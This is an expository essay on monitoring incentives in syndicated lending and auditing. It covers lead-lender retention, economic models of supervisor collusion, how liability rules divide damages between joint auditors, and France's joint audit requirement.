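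*Do Lead Arrangers Retain Their Lead Shares?* (Blickle, Fleckenstein and colleagues, 2020, revised January 2026) cites Sufi (2007) and Ivashina (2009) in support of this view. Both studies used lenders' shares at the time the loan was made. Sufi examined how the lead's share varied with how hard the borrower was for outsiders to assess. If leads keep more of the loans to hard-to-assess borrowers, participants may be insisting on it as a safeguard, but this is only indirect evidence about what the lead does after the loan is made. Other research comes closer to isolating the effect of the lead's share. It found that leads at greater risk of running short of cash kept smaller shares and that their borrowers then performed worse, even though these leads had not picked worse borrowers.

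Researchers can rarely observe how banks monitor borrowers, but *Bank monitoring* (Gustafson, Ivanov and Meisenzahl, 2021) measured it directly. It found that banks typically demand information from the borrower at least once a month, but that only about 20% of the loans involved "active monitoring", meaning a site visit or an appraisal by an outside firm. Banks monitored more when the lead lender had stronger incentives, as the stake argument predicts, and when information was more valuable. They also monitored more after a borrower's finances deteriorated or it drew on a credit line.

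A site visit to a healthy company may not be worth its cost, so the low rate of active monitoring doesn't show that banks neglected the other 80% of loans. Loans that were monitored more heavily had more violations of covenants (conditions that the borrower promises to meet) and more renegotiations later. Banks probably watch troubled borrowers more closely and also notice more of what goes wrong, so we can't measure the benefit of monitoring by simply comparing outcomes.

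More recent evidence on the value of monitoring comes from *Bank Monitoring with On‐Site Inspections* (2026), which uses a bank's internal records of construction loans that were not syndicated. Both increases in inspections and the threat of them were associated with fewer defaults, and the bank refused more of the requests for funds from borrowers with bad inspection reports. It inspected more often when the local economy weakened or when it was in financial difficulty itself. This suggests that monitoring does more than divide up a fixed profit, contrary to the assumption in Khalil and colleagues' model. But the bank was the only lender on these loans, so it had nobody to free-ride on.

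### When the lead sells its whole share

Many lead lenders don't keep their shares of the loans, which weakens the argument about retained shares. Blickle and colleagues used a registry kept by American bank supervisors to track who owned 71,007 loans to 25,839 borrowers between 1993 and 2018. Earlier studies mostly had data on the lenders only at the start of each loan.

Banks usually keep credit lines, which a company can draw on as it needs money, but they often sell institutional term loans, mainly to investment funds. An institutional loan typically started with about five lenders and had around 180 within ten days. The lead lender's average share fell from 47% to 13% in that time, and to 6% within a year.

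Blickle and colleagues count a loan as sold if the lead holds less than 0.5% of it. By that measure, leads soon sold their whole share in 48% of institutional term loans, compared with 12% of term loans held mainly by banks and 3% of credit lines. By value, sold loans rose from under 3% of outstanding loans in 1995 to around 40% towards the end of the period. The lead was also about as likely to sell as any other bank in the syndicate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that participants rely on the lead to keep its share.

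Blickle and colleagues found that loans the lead had sold did about as well as the others or slightly better, depending on the comparison. If a stake in the particular loan were essential, the sold loans should have done worse. The researchers looked at whether a borrower later missed payments and whether bank examiners downgraded the loan. They compared loans of similar risk that the same lead had arranged at about the same time, and left out those already in default when they first appeared in the registry. In one estimate, a sold loan was 1.5 percentage points less likely to run into payment trouble, a sizeable difference given that only 2.6% of all loans in the sample ever did.

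This result is surprising if one expects lenders to put in more effort when they have more at stake. It also contrasts with evidence, cited by Blickle and colleagues, that American mortgage lenders who sold their loans screened borrowers less carefully. Still, loan performance is an indirect measure of monitoring. Investors may have refused to buy loans that looked doubtful, leaving the lead lender with the worse ones, and the researchers could adjust only for risks they could observe.

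### What else could keep the lead careful

Some leads that sold a term loan could lose a lot if the borrower failed, because they still had a credit line to the same borrower. About half of term loans come with such a credit line, and the lead usually keeps it. Credit lines also increasingly carry the covenants that require regular checks on the borrower, according to research that Blickle and colleagues cite.

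But this explains only part of the result. The lead's total exposure to the borrower fell to almost zero at some point for 17% of institutional term loans, or roughly $200 billion of lending. These loans did not perform worse either.

A temporary stake may help to explain why. A lead normally commits to providing the money before it has found buyers, so it may be left with a bad loan. Blickle and colleagues found that leads were less likely to sell a loan if bad news about the borrower emerged while they were still looking for buyers. This risk gives a lead good reason to investigate the borrower before it lends, but much less reason to keep monitoring after the sale, when free-riding is most likely.

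Some banks seem to keep monitoring borrowers closely after selling most of a loan, even when the money they still have at risk seems too small to justify the cost, according to work by Sheila Jiang of the University of Florida (University of Florida, 2024). One possible reason is that borrowers come back to renegotiate. Blickle and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jiang and others which found that lead lenders can profit from those negotiations, which gives them a reason to stay well informed. Other studies they cite suggest that some banks can monitor cheaply because they provide the borrower with other services, or that private equity owners do some of the monitoring instead.

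Reputation could motivate the lead both before and after the sale. A bank that regularly arranges loans needs the same investors to buy from it again, and it can still lose that future business after it has sold a loan. Blickle and colleagues found that a lead's market share fell after loans it had arranged missed payments or received poor ratings from examiners. This is consistent with reputation keeping leads careful, but it doesn't show how much of their monitoring is due to reputation, since a bank could also lose market share because its usual clients were in financial trouble. Reputation also depends on investors finding out about failures and knowing whom to blame. This is fairly easy with a syndicated loan, because the lenders know when a payment has been missed and which bank arranged the loan.

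## A second supervisor as protection against collusion

A monitor that does all its checking can still fail if it agrees to hide a problem it finds. In DeAngelo's terms, this lowers the chance that an auditor reports an error, not the chance that it finds one. The main theoretical argument for a second monitor is that it makes such agreements harder to reach.

### Paying the supervisor to keep quiet

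Tirole set out the basic model in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) and published it in 1986. A principal, such as a company's shareholders, relies on an agent, such as its manager. A supervisor, such as an auditor, sees more of the agent's work than the principal can and reports on it. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer inspects a sample and tells the owner how many faulty ones he found.

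If the worker cannot pay the engineer, the owner can solve her problem by giving the engineer a flat salary, so that he has no reason to lie, and paying the worker less when the report is bad. But the worker then gains from a better report, and if he can secretly share that gain with the engineer, the engineer will understate the faults. In the simplest version of the example, where the owner sees only that the parts have arrived, she then gains nothing by employing the engineer.

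Tirole expected most of these hidden payments to be something other than money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and told managers little. In auditing, the most likely bribe is probably the promise of next year's fee. Tirole also argued that long relationships help such deals survive, and that this is one reason organisations hire consultants and move officials around.

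The principal could try to outbid the agent. Suppose a manager is hiding £100,000 that he would lose if the auditor told the truth. He would pay up to £100,000 for silence, so the shareholders would have to offer the auditor as much to tell the truth and would gain nothing by learning it.

Threatening the manager with a fine makes this worse. If exposure would also cost him a £50,000 fine, silence is worth £150,000 to him. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found that raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe he may offer, which makes it more expensive to keep the auditor honest. They therefore concluded that shareholders should not aim for maximum deterrence.

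Their model has internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, and external auditors, who are expensive but always honest. The best contract may call for random external audits, which saves money and still leaves the manager and the internal auditor at risk of exposure. But this solution assumes that the external auditors can't be corrupted. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996) considers a principal who can't tell whether an auditor is honest. A reward for refusing bribes then also goes to auditors who would have refused anyway, so it can be cheaper to let the dishonest ones collude.

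### Two supervisors who can expose each other

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, dropped the assumption of an honest outsider. If every supervisor can be bribed, a second can watch the first, but then someone has to watch the second, and so on without end. They solve this by having the two supervisors watch each other.

Suppose again that the agent is hiding £100,000. Two supervisors examine him at the same time, and each obtains proof of the hidden money. The agent offers each a bribe to report finding nothing, and they then report separately. If the reports differ, the truthful supervisor can prove his case, so the principal rewards him and punishes the other. If the reports agree, each supervisor gets only his wage from the principal.

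One honest report costs the agent the whole £100,000, so he has to bribe both supervisors and can afford at most £50,000 each. In this example, the reward is £60,000 and the punishment is as bad as losing £70,000. The table shows each supervisor's gain in thousands of pounds, with the first supervisor's listed first.

| | Second tells the truth | Second lies |
|---|---|---|
| First tells the truth | 0, 0 | 60, −20 |
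| First lies | −20, 60 | 50, 50 |

If a supervisor expects the other to tell the truth, he gets 0 by telling the truth and −20 by lying. If he expects the other to lie, he gets 60 by telling the truth and 50 by lying. Each therefore tells the truth whatever he expects the other to do, although both would be better off if both lied. This prisoner's dilemma keeps them from colluding if the punishment is at least as large as the bribe and the reward is larger than the bribe.

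The scheme is also cheap. Since both supervisors tell the truth, the principal never has to pay the reward and recovers the £100,000 for the cost of two wages. However, the reward must not exceed £100,000, or the agent could let a supervisor expose him and share the reward.

### Sending the second supervisor only some of the time

Kofman and Lawarrée suspected that the second supervisor's wage was the main reason such schemes are not more common, so they asked whether the principal could send the second supervisor less often and make up for it with a harsher punishment. In this version the supervisors visit one after the other, and a second visit can follow only if the first supervisor reports nothing.

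Suppose the principal sends a second supervisor after half of such reports, offers a reward of £90,000 and tells neither supervisor whether he is first or second. If supervisors expect each other to take bribes, the punishment does not deter them, however large it is, because they don't expect to be exposed. A supervisor who is sent has a one-in-three chance of being second, and honesty earns him the reward only if he is. Refusing the bribe is therefore worth £30,000 on average, and the agent can easily pay more than that because he can afford about £67,000 per visit.

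Always telling the second supervisor that he is second doesn't help either. He knows that the first one lied, and he won't keep quiet for less than £90,000. But the first supervisor knows that the agent will pay this, so he sees no danger of being exposed and keeps quiet for almost nothing. The agent still comes out nearly £10,000 ahead.

The principal can solve this by telling the second supervisor his position only some of the time, without letting the agent know when. Suppose the principal tells him half the time. A supervisor who hears nothing then has a 20% chance of being second, so by taking a bribe he gives up an expected £18,000 in reward. He also has a 20% chance of being first and having an informed supervisor follow and expose him. If the punishment is equivalent to £250,000, that risk costs him £50,000, so he wants a bribe of at least £68,000. The agent now expects to lose his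 hidden money a quarter of the time and can offer at most £60,000, so they can't agree on a bribe.

In this example, the punishment must exceed £210,000 and the reward £80,000. When both supervisors always came, a punishment of £50,000 was enough, and the reward needed to be only a little higher. An occasional second supervisor is therefore sufficient only when the principal can punish a corrupt supervisor very severely.

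### Splitting what each regulator knows

In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, the supervisors see the same facts, so one can contradict the other. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that a government can also gain by giving regulators different facts. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, explain that a regulator who knows only some of the facts bargains less effectively with the firm over a secret deal.

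Suppose that a firm may have two secrets, one about its costs and one about its customers. Hiding either is worth £30,000 if it is the firm's only secret, but hiding both is worth £100,000. A single regulator who discovered both could demand £100,000 for silence. If two regulators each discover one, neither knows whether the other secret exists, so neither can demand more than £30,000 and be sure of getting it. Together they can extract £60,000, so the government can keep them honest with a smaller reward than a single regulator would need.

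The saving depends on the secrets being worth more together than apart. It also depends on regulators making only offers that the firm is certain to accept, a condition that Laffont and Martimort impose. A regulator willing to risk a refusal might demand £70,000. Hiriart and colleagues also cite work by Shleifer and Vishny, in which several officials each set their own bribe and the firm pays too much in total.

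Hiriart and colleagues study a different division of work, between a monitor that inspects a firm before any accident and one that investigates afterwards. The investigator may uncover both the firm's carelessness and a bribe to the inspector, which makes the inspector harder to bribe. They give the example of Canada, where the transport department once set safety rules for airlines and also investigated their accidents. After complaints about the department's independence, the government created a separate board to investigate accidents.

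Governments may also create two agencies so that competition between them limits their discretion. Aubert and Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation in developing countries*, think it plausible that the US Congress had this aim in 1914, when it created the Federal Trade Commission with powers that overlapped those of the Department of Justice. The official reason was the department's workload, but a new bureau inside the department could have handled that.

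### How much of this applies to a joint audit

The prisoner's dilemma requires separate reports, but joint auditors sign a common one. Suppose one firm has secretly agreed to overlook a problem and its partner insists on reporting it. The first firm can back down before they sign. It loses the bribe but escapes punishment, and its partner earns no reward, so the −20 and the 60 in the table both become 0. Agreeing to overlook the problem then costs a firm nothing if its partner objects, and earns it £50,000 if its partner overlooks the problem too.

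The French rule that joint auditors must publish their disagreements protects a firm that wants to speak out. But a corrupt firm can still avoid a public disagreement by privately giving way. A joint audit therefore gives each firm something like a veto over a false report, but not the rewards and punishments that would make a self-interested firm use it.

The principal must also be able to establish who was right. *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (1999) describes the information in Tirole's model as "hard", which roughly means that a supervisor can hide it but others can verify it once he reveals it. A forged invoice is hard information in this sense, but an estimate of what a lawsuit will cost is not, because two honest auditors may disagree about it. Punishing whoever turns out to be wrong could discourage both from giving an independent view.

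Kofman and Lawarrée also assume that a supervisor can't invent evidence against an innocent agent. Without that assumption, rewards for exposing wrongdoing encourage supervisors to extort money from agents, as Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008) found in *Bribery vs. extortion*. They also found that it may be better to tolerate some bribery than to risk extortion.

Auditors must also expect to lose more from punishment than they gain from a bribe, and a joint audit can help with this even when the firms sign a common report. Suppose signing false accounts leads to an average loss of £80,000 through lawsuits or lost clients. A single firm would accept a £100,000 bribe. Two firms sharing that bribe equally would get £50,000 each, so both would refuse if each stood to lose the full £80,000. But if they split the loss, each would risk only £40,000 and both would accept. The amount each firm stands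 to lose therefore affects both how hard it looks for errors and how easily a client can bribe it.

Joint audits fall furthest short of the condition that the supervisors must not collude with each other. Kofman and Lawarrée say that the principal has to stop them from communicating. They think this is reasonable when she can choose from a large pool of supervisors, but say that repeating the game makes collusion more likely. Joint auditors have to talk to each other, and they may share a client for years. If a manager had another £100,000 to hide every year, a firm that betrayed its partner would gain an extra £10,000 once and give up £50,000 in every later year.

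Joint auditors who divide the fieldwork keep some of their knowledge separate, as Laffont and Martimort would advise, but they then share much of it in the cross-review. A regulator that inspects a sample of audit files is probably closer to Kofman and Lawarrée's random external auditor than a second joint auditor is.

### More honest but less thorough

Kofman and Lawarrée assume that supervising takes no effort and always reveals the truth. This lets them study honesty on its own, but it excludes the temptation to leave the work to the other supervisor. In practice, adding a second supervisor can make the first both more honest, because secret deals become riskier, and less thorough, because there is someone else to rely on.

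Suppose a firm working alone finds 60% of material errors and reports 70% of those it finds, which gives an audit quality of 42%. With a partner, the two firms together find only 50% but report 95% of those, and quality rises to 47.5%. If the firm working alone had already reported 95%, its quality would have been 57%, and adding the same partner would have lowered it. A second auditor is most valuable where clients have strong influence over their auditors, and least valuable where the auditors are independent but tempted to save time.

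Low effort can also weaken the protection against collusion, because a supervisor who hasn't looked cannot contradict a lie. In the example with two simultaneous supervisors, a £50,000 bribe and a punishment worth £70,000, lying becomes attractive once the chance that the other supervisor finds and reports the truth falls below about 71%. The agent may also be able to offer a larger bribe, since he needn't pay a supervisor who has found nothing.

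The agent can also pay a supervisor not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this kind of deal to Tirole's model. Such a deal may be harder to punish than a false report, because a supervisor who stops checking has no evidence to hide and can claim an honest oversight.

Separate reports could discourage laziness as well as lying. If the principal punished any supervisor who missed what the other found, each would have a reason to look, provided it expected the other to look too. If both were lazy, their reports would agree and neither would be punished. When two firms issue one common report, outsiders cannot make this comparison because they don't see which firm found the problem.

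## How liability rules change the effort of co-responsible checkers

How much a monitor stands to lose depends partly on the law. When two audit firms sign the same false accounts and investors sue, a court ruling or settlement determines how much each firm pays, and the firms can anticipate this when they plan their work. Liability rules differ in how they divide damages between defendants and in whether a careful firm has to pay at all.

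### Three lawsuits over the same $100

An investor loses $100 because two audit firms, equally at fault, missed the same fraud. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $100 from either firm or part of it from each, as *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) explains. If one firm is bankrupt, the other pays everything.

Now suppose both firms are solvent and the investor collects the $100 from the first. A right of contribution lets that firm sue the second for its $50 share. Without this right, whichever firm the investor sues bears the whole loss. Even with it, a firm that has paid can recover nothing if the other firm has no money.

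Under proportionate liability, she can collect only $50 from each firm. If one is bankrupt, she loses $50.

If both firms can pay and she wins against both, each ends up paying $50 under either proportionate liability or joint and several liability with contribution. The results differ when one firm can't pay, or when she can prove her case against only one. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Joint and Several Liability* describes one compromise between the two rules, using a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 10% at fault, one defendant 40% and an insolvent defendant 50%. The victim and the solvent defendant divide the missing $50,000 in proportion to their fault, so the solvent defendant pays $80,000 instead of the $40,000 it would owe under proportionate liability.

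### Why a standard of care can restore effort

The detection model assumed strict liability, under which a firm pays for a missed flaw no matter how carefully it looked. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if its work did not meet the standard of due care.

In the earlier example, the loss is £400,000 and k is £1m. In the best outcome, each of two firms finds the flaw 29% of the time and spends about £41,000 on checking. Under strict liability with damages split equally, each finds it only 17% of the time, spends about £14,000 on checking and expects to pay £139,000 in damages.

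Suppose a court can tell how thoroughly each firm worked, and excuses any firm that reached the 29% level. A firm that was splitting the damages can now escape them by spending £41,000 in total, so it does. Its partner would face the whole loss if it stayed careless, so it has even more reason to do the same. Neither firm then expects to pay damages, so how the law divides them no longer weakens the incentive to check. Holmström's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that nobody can observe individual effort.

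Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, showed that negligence rules can work this way when courts have perfect information, with or without contribution. Kornhauser and Revesz found that the choice between joint and proportionate liability can still matter. In their model, two firms dump waste at one landfill, and a careless firm pays only for the extra harm its carelessness causes. If the other firm was careful, joint and several liability makes the careless firm pay for all of that extra harm. Proportionate liability makes it pay for only part, because the rest is attributed to the careful firm, from which the victim can recover nothing. In the audit example, a firm that paid for only half of the extra harm would cut its detection rate from 29% to 14%, even with a careful partner.

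The perfect-information result also implies that nobody is ever negligent, which is hard to reconcile with the lawsuits that auditors lose and settle. Courts make mistakes, and the experimental design in *Credibility of Financial Reporting and Auditor Independence Under Alternative Legal Systems* (Yu, 2006) allows for them. An auditor who misses a problem has a 30% chance of being held liable after working hard and a 70% chance otherwise. If careful firms expect to pay damages sometimes, how those damages are divided matters again. A standard of care probably works better for fieldwork, which leaves a paper trail, than for the cross-review, where a light reading is hard to prove.

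Guttel notes that parties who share liability may take too many precautions, rather than too few, when one party's precautions make another's more effective. But in the cross-review, the two firms' efforts are mostly substitutes.

### A partner that can pay only a tenth

Insolvency makes the choice between the two rules matter even under strict liability. In an illustrative example, L/k is again 0.4, but a large firm now audits with an equally skilled small firm that can pay only a tenth of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the large firm must cover the other 90%. Under proportionate liability, it owes half, and investors do not recover the remaining 40%.

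| Partner and liability rule | Large firm finds | Partner finds | Together they find | Loss plus checking cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent partner, half each | 17% | 17% | 31% | 0.306k |
| Weak partner, large firm covers the remainder | 35% | 3% | 37% | 0.315k |
| Weak partner, large firm owes only half | 19% | 3% | 22% | 0.331k |

Under joint and several liability, the pair with a weak partner finds more flaws than two solvent firms do, because the large firm has nearly a full stake. The pair's total cost is slightly higher because one firm does almost all the checking. Under proportionate liability, detection falls to 22%, little more than half of what the large firm would achieve alone with a full stake.

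This advantage of joint and several liability depends on the large firm being able to pay. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a "domino" effect, in which one polluter's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent too. A firm that has to cover an insolvent polluter's share can end up owing more than its assets are worth, and dumping more waste then costs it nothing. The smaller bill under proportionate liability may keep the firm solvent and careful, so neither rule is always better.

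The domino effect doesn't arise in the detection example because the loss is a fixed sum. A large firm with assets worth 60% of the loss would still have that 60% at stake. The effect could arise for an audit firm that already faces claims larger than its assets, since one more failed audit would add nothing to what it can lose.

### Can a smaller bill make an auditor more careful?

Most models of these rules in auditing pair the auditor with the manager who prepared the accounts, not with a second auditor. The manager is often the defendant who cannot pay, because lawsuits tend to follow a company's collapse.

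Feess and Nell (1998), in *The Manager and the Auditor in a Double Moral Hazard Setting*, apply Holmström's result to an auditor and a manager who share the damages under strict liability. They propose a fee that the manager pays only if the auditor finds an error. For example, if an undetected error causes £100 of damage and an auditor working at the efficient level would miss 40% of errors, the manager is liable for £40, the auditor is liable for £60, and the fee is £40. The auditor gains £100 by finding an error (£60 saved and £40 earned). The manager pays £40 whether or not the auditor finds it, which equals the average damage from each error she makes (40% of £100). Both therefore have the right incentive, but professional codes of ethics forbid such fees.

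Chan and Pae (1998), in *An Analysis of the Economic Consequences of the Proportionate Liability Rule*, show that proportionate liability can reduce audit effort, lawsuits and fees. But it can also raise social welfare, as less monitoring sometimes did in the lending model.

Proportionate liability can even reduce audit risk, the chance that an auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong, because a court may assign less blame to an auditor that did more work. For example, a quick audit might miss a fraud 50% of the time and a thorough one 40% of the time, with damages of $100. If the auditor must pay the full amount whenever it misses the fraud, being thorough reduces its expected bill from $50 to $40. If the court instead assigns it 60% of the blame after a quick audit but only 20% after a thorough one, the expected bill falls from $30 to $8. The auditor pays less under proportionate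 liability, but being thorough saves it $22 rather than $10.

*Evidence of Fraud, Audit Risk and Audit Liability Regimes* finds that proportionate liability lowers audit risk when the auditor decides only how much effort to make and extra effort reduces liability enough. The result does not hold when the evidence is inconclusive and the auditor must also decide what it means, plausibly because lower liability makes it less risky to give a client the benefit of the doubt. This is a serious limitation because auditors often have to judge estimates.

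### The American reform of 1995

By the early 1990s, American audit firms were campaigning against joint and several liability. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest firm, went bankrupt in 1990 because of costly lawsuits, according to *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020). Mednick (1994), a partner at Arthur Andersen, complained that plaintiffs sued accounting firms as "deep pocket" defendants to extract settlements, regardless of the firms' responsibility for the loss.

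Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Under the text published by GovInfo, the US government's document service, a defendant in a private securities suit is jointly and severally liable only if it "knowingly" broke the law, and recklessness does not count as knowledge. Otherwise it owes damages in proportion to its share of the blame.

The Act partly protects investors when a defendant can't pay. The other defendants must contribute to the missing share, but each pays at most 50% more than its own share. If the investor is an individual with a net worth below $200,000 who lost more than a tenth of it, the other defendants are jointly and severally liable for the missing share. Defendants who pay extra can seek contribution from those who should have paid.

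In the weak-partner example, this compromise would raise the large firm's share of ordinary investors' losses from 50% to at most 75%. The pair would then find at most 31% of flaws, compared with 22% and 37% under the two pure rules.

Yu points out that under the Act, an auditor who misses a misstatement through poor work pays only a proportionate share of the damages, while one who finds it and knowingly approves the accounts can owe the full amount. For a pair of auditors, such a rule would keep the full penalty for collusion but weaken the penalty for free-riding, because a firm that never looked closely at its partner's work would usually lack the knowledge that triggers full liability.

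The Act's effect on audits is hard to isolate because it changed several things at once. It also required plaintiffs to present stronger evidence of wrongful intent at the start of a case, and it wrote into law auditors' duty to assess whether a client could survive (Journal of Accountancy, 2001). The American securities regulator, the SEC, argued in 2000 that the reduced threat of lawsuits could affect auditors' behaviour, according to *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002).

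Changes in state law provide a cleaner test of whether liability matters, but they don't test how best to divide it. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (2013) examined going-concern opinions, in which auditors warn that a company may not survive the coming year. Auditors were more likely to give this warning to distressed clients in high-liability states. California in 1992 and New Jersey in 1995 sharply restricted the right of third parties, such as investors and lenders, to sue auditors for negligence. Warnings to companies there then became less common relative to those elsewhere. This suggests that auditors give fewer warnings when they face less liability, but some of the warnings they stopped giving may have been false alarms.

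*Litigation Risk and Abnormal Accruals* (2010) also found that, between 1989 and 2007, auditors restrained abnormal accruals more at clients where the auditor faced a greater risk of being sued. Abnormal accruals are the part of reported earnings that neither cash flows nor a statistical model of normal accounting adjustments explains, and researchers often treat them as a sign of manipulation.

Other evidence is less favourable to auditor liability. Some American states limit an auditor's ability to blame a negligent client when a third party sues. Translational Research Center's *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* summarises a study of changes in this rule between 2000 and 2015. Companies later had to correct their accounts less often when states made clients bear more of the liability, but the study found no significant change when states made auditors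 bear more. Making the companies that prepare the accounts more careful may therefore do more good than putting more pressure on their auditors.

Auditors' legal risk also fell for reasons other than how damages are divided. Honigsberg and colleagues found that shareholders sued auditors less often over the period from 1996 to 2016, and courts dismissed more of the suits. Shareholders became less likely to sue the auditor even after a company made a severe correction to its accounts, so better audits cannot explain the whole decline. The researchers attribute part of the decline to the Supreme Court's 2011 *Janus* ruling, which narrowed who can be liable for a misleading statement. They caution that auditors still face risks from regulators and state law.

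Nearly all suits that survive an early motion to dismiss are settled, so juries rarely set the percentages of blame. The 1995 rule therefore influences auditors mostly through what each side expects would happen at trial.

### France, Europe and the case for each rule

France holds auditors liable for their faults, so its law is closer to negligence than to strict liability. When faults by both joint auditors contribute to the same loss, French courts can hold them liable *in solidum*. The victim can then collect the full amount from either firm, and the firms settle their shares afterwards.

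In a non-binding recommendation of June 2008, the European Commission urged EU member states to limit auditors' civil liability, except where an auditor intentionally breached its duties. It suggested doing this through a cap on damages, a rule that auditors pay only for their own contribution to the loss, or a contractual limit agreed with the client.

A cap affects free-riding differently from proportionate liability. If each firm's liability were capped at 30% of the loss, an auditor working alone would have a 30% stake, and adding a second auditor with its own cap would not reduce it. But the stake would be small from the start, and neither firm would have to cover much of what the other could not pay.

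Joint and several liability makes each joint auditor, rather than investors, bear the risk that the other is insolvent. Joint auditors can examine each other's finances and work, which most investors cannot. The rule also helps victims who have difficulty proving their case. In an example from Kornhauser and Revesz, a plaintiff with a $100 claim has a 50% chance of winning against each of two equally responsible defendants. If the two outcomes are independent, she recovers $75 on average under joint and several liability but only $50 under proportionate liability. The higher recovery is fairer if both defendants are responsible, but it overcharges them if the 50% reflects doubt about whether they are.

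The main objection is that a firm may pay for somebody else's fault. If one defendant is 25% to blame and the other 75%, and the outcomes are again independent, their average payments are $31.25 and $43.75. The first has a third of the second's blame but pays about 70% as much. This imbalance disappears if both defendants can pay and the plaintiff always either wins against both or loses to both. Joint auditors sign the same opinion and review each other's files, so their outcomes in court are probably closely linked. For them, the unfairness comes mainly from partners that can't pay, and a large firm can avoid it by refusing to work with a financially weak firm.

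The other argument for limiting liability is that a huge judgment could destroy an audit firm. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, Talley (2006), in *Cataclysmic Liability Risk Among Big Four Auditors*, estimated the chance of losing one of the remaining Big Four firms. The chance of a loss within a year was generally below 50%, and usually well below it. Over five years, it could exceed 50% under some plausible assumptions. All four firms have survived the two decades since. Talley had warned that such projections held many things constant, and that he might have overstated the risk by ignoring what the firms could do to reduce it.

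The danger would be a particular problem for joint audits, because large companies would have fewer pairs of auditors to choose from if one of the Big Four failed. Joint and several liability also makes one firm's insolvency more expensive for its co-auditors, who may be facing lawsuits over the same accounts at the time.

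## France's joint audit rule and what it costs and achieves

French law tries to keep both joint auditors working partly through liability, since each firm may have to pay for the other's mistakes. It also regulates how they plan the audit, divide it and check each other's share, and a public regulator inspects some of their files.

### Who needs two auditors

The rule covers banks and companies that publish group accounts, as well as finance companies, investment firms and political parties above certain size limits. Each needs at least two auditors, and a few have three.

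Only 5.3% of the roughly 200,000 French organisations with a statutory audit had joint auditors in 2024, according to *Suivi du marché du contrôle légal des comptes* (2025), a market report from H2A, the regulator that replaced H3C in January 2024. The share was about 57% among public-interest entities. Listed companies averaged 1.9 auditors each, while insurers and mutual societies averaged 1.3.

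A company appoints its auditors for six financial years. H3C argued that a long appointment makes auditors more independent, because the client can't dismiss one that has raised serious concerns. This should weaken the leverage that DeAngelo said clients have over their auditors. However, a long appointment also gives two firms time to get into the habit of reviewing each other's work only lightly.

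The requirement has survived several recent changes to the rules around it. A 2019 law raised the size above which a French company needs any auditor at all. The number of audited organisations fell by 17% between 2021 and 2024, but the number of joint appointments rose slightly, from 20,684 to 21,188. France has also extended the method to sustainability reports. If a company appoints several verifiers for its report, they must work together on the same terms as joint auditors, according to H2A's *Mission de certification des informations de durabilité* (2024).

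### How the two firms work

*NEP-100. Audit des comptes réalisé par plusieurs commissaires aux comptes* (2023), a professional standard from the French auditors' institute (CNCC), sets the working rules for joint audits. A government order approved it in July 2023 to replace a 2011 version.

Before the firms agree on a work programme and divide it, each must study the company and assess the risks for itself. They must balance the division, taking account of both the hours and the experience of the staff. H3C presumed that a division was balanced if neither firm had more than 60% of the hours and fees, and unbalanced if one had more than 70% of either.

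The firms must also regularly change how they divide the work. For example, one firm might audit a retailer's stock while the other audits its debts, and they might swap after a couple of years.

Each firm then reviews the other's work. It has to judge whether its partner did the agreed work, whether the evidence is strong enough to support an opinion and whether the conclusions make sense. It must record this review in its own file. If it isn't satisfied, it decides whether more work is necessary and discusses this with its partner. Near the end, each firm also checks for itself that the accounts are consistent as a whole. Both then sign the report, noting any disagreement in it.

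Several of these duties make free-riding harder. The balanced division of work stops one firm from collecting a fee for a token share, and French regulators issued guidance on it after finding unbalanced divisions in some audits. Since each firm must assess the risks itself, neither can just adopt its partner's view of where to look. Changing which firm audits what probably helps too, because a firm that skimps on auditing the stock this year knows its partner may examine the stock later and notice.

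The written record matters most for the cross-review, because it lets an inspector see some effort that would otherwise stay hidden. But a firm can still fill in the paperwork without reading its partner's file carefully.

Penalties also put pressure on each firm. The disciplinary authorities assess each joint auditor's fault separately, so one firm's penalty needn't reduce the other's. This gives both firms closer to a full stake than dividing damages between them does. In civil cases, courts treat joint auditors as sharing the opinion they signed unless the report records a disagreement, so a firm can protect itself from liability for an opinion it didn't share by stating its objection in the report.

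But H3C also pointed out that auditors' professional insurance covers the risk of having to pay all the damages. Insurance makes victims more likely to recover their money, but it also reduces what a firm loses when it neglects its co-auditor's file, unless the insurer raises its premium afterwards.

### What inspectors find in the files

Inspections suggest that many firms don't follow these rules properly. In 2024, inspectors visited 53 firms that audit public-interest entities, according to H2A's *Synthèse du programme de contrôle 2024*. They made 97 checks of compliance with the joint audit standard and found deficiencies with more than limited effects in 61% of them, compared with 39% across all auditing standards. The rate for the joint audit standard was 66% in audits of public-interest entities and 54% in the firms' other audits.

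H2A drew particular attention to how the firms reviewed each other's work. In some of the weaker audits, it was unclear whether they had done so at all.

One would expect this if firms save effort where it is easiest to trust a partner. But a record may also be missing because a firm did the review and failed to document it. The inspectors deliberately chose riskier audits, and H2A warns against extrapolating from them to all audits. A few other standards had even higher deficiency rates.

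The standard for group audits had the same 61% rate. It requires the firm that signs the group accounts to assess the work of the auditors of important subsidiaries, even in a single audit. Auditors may therefore be bad at checking other auditors' work in general, not only when they share responsibility with them.

### Whether two auditors cost more

A second firm has to learn the client's business, coordinate with the first firm and read its file, so one would expect a joint audit to cost more than a single one. H3C accepted this and mentioned estimates of the extra cost from 10% to 30%. It thought better audits would justify an increase of that size.

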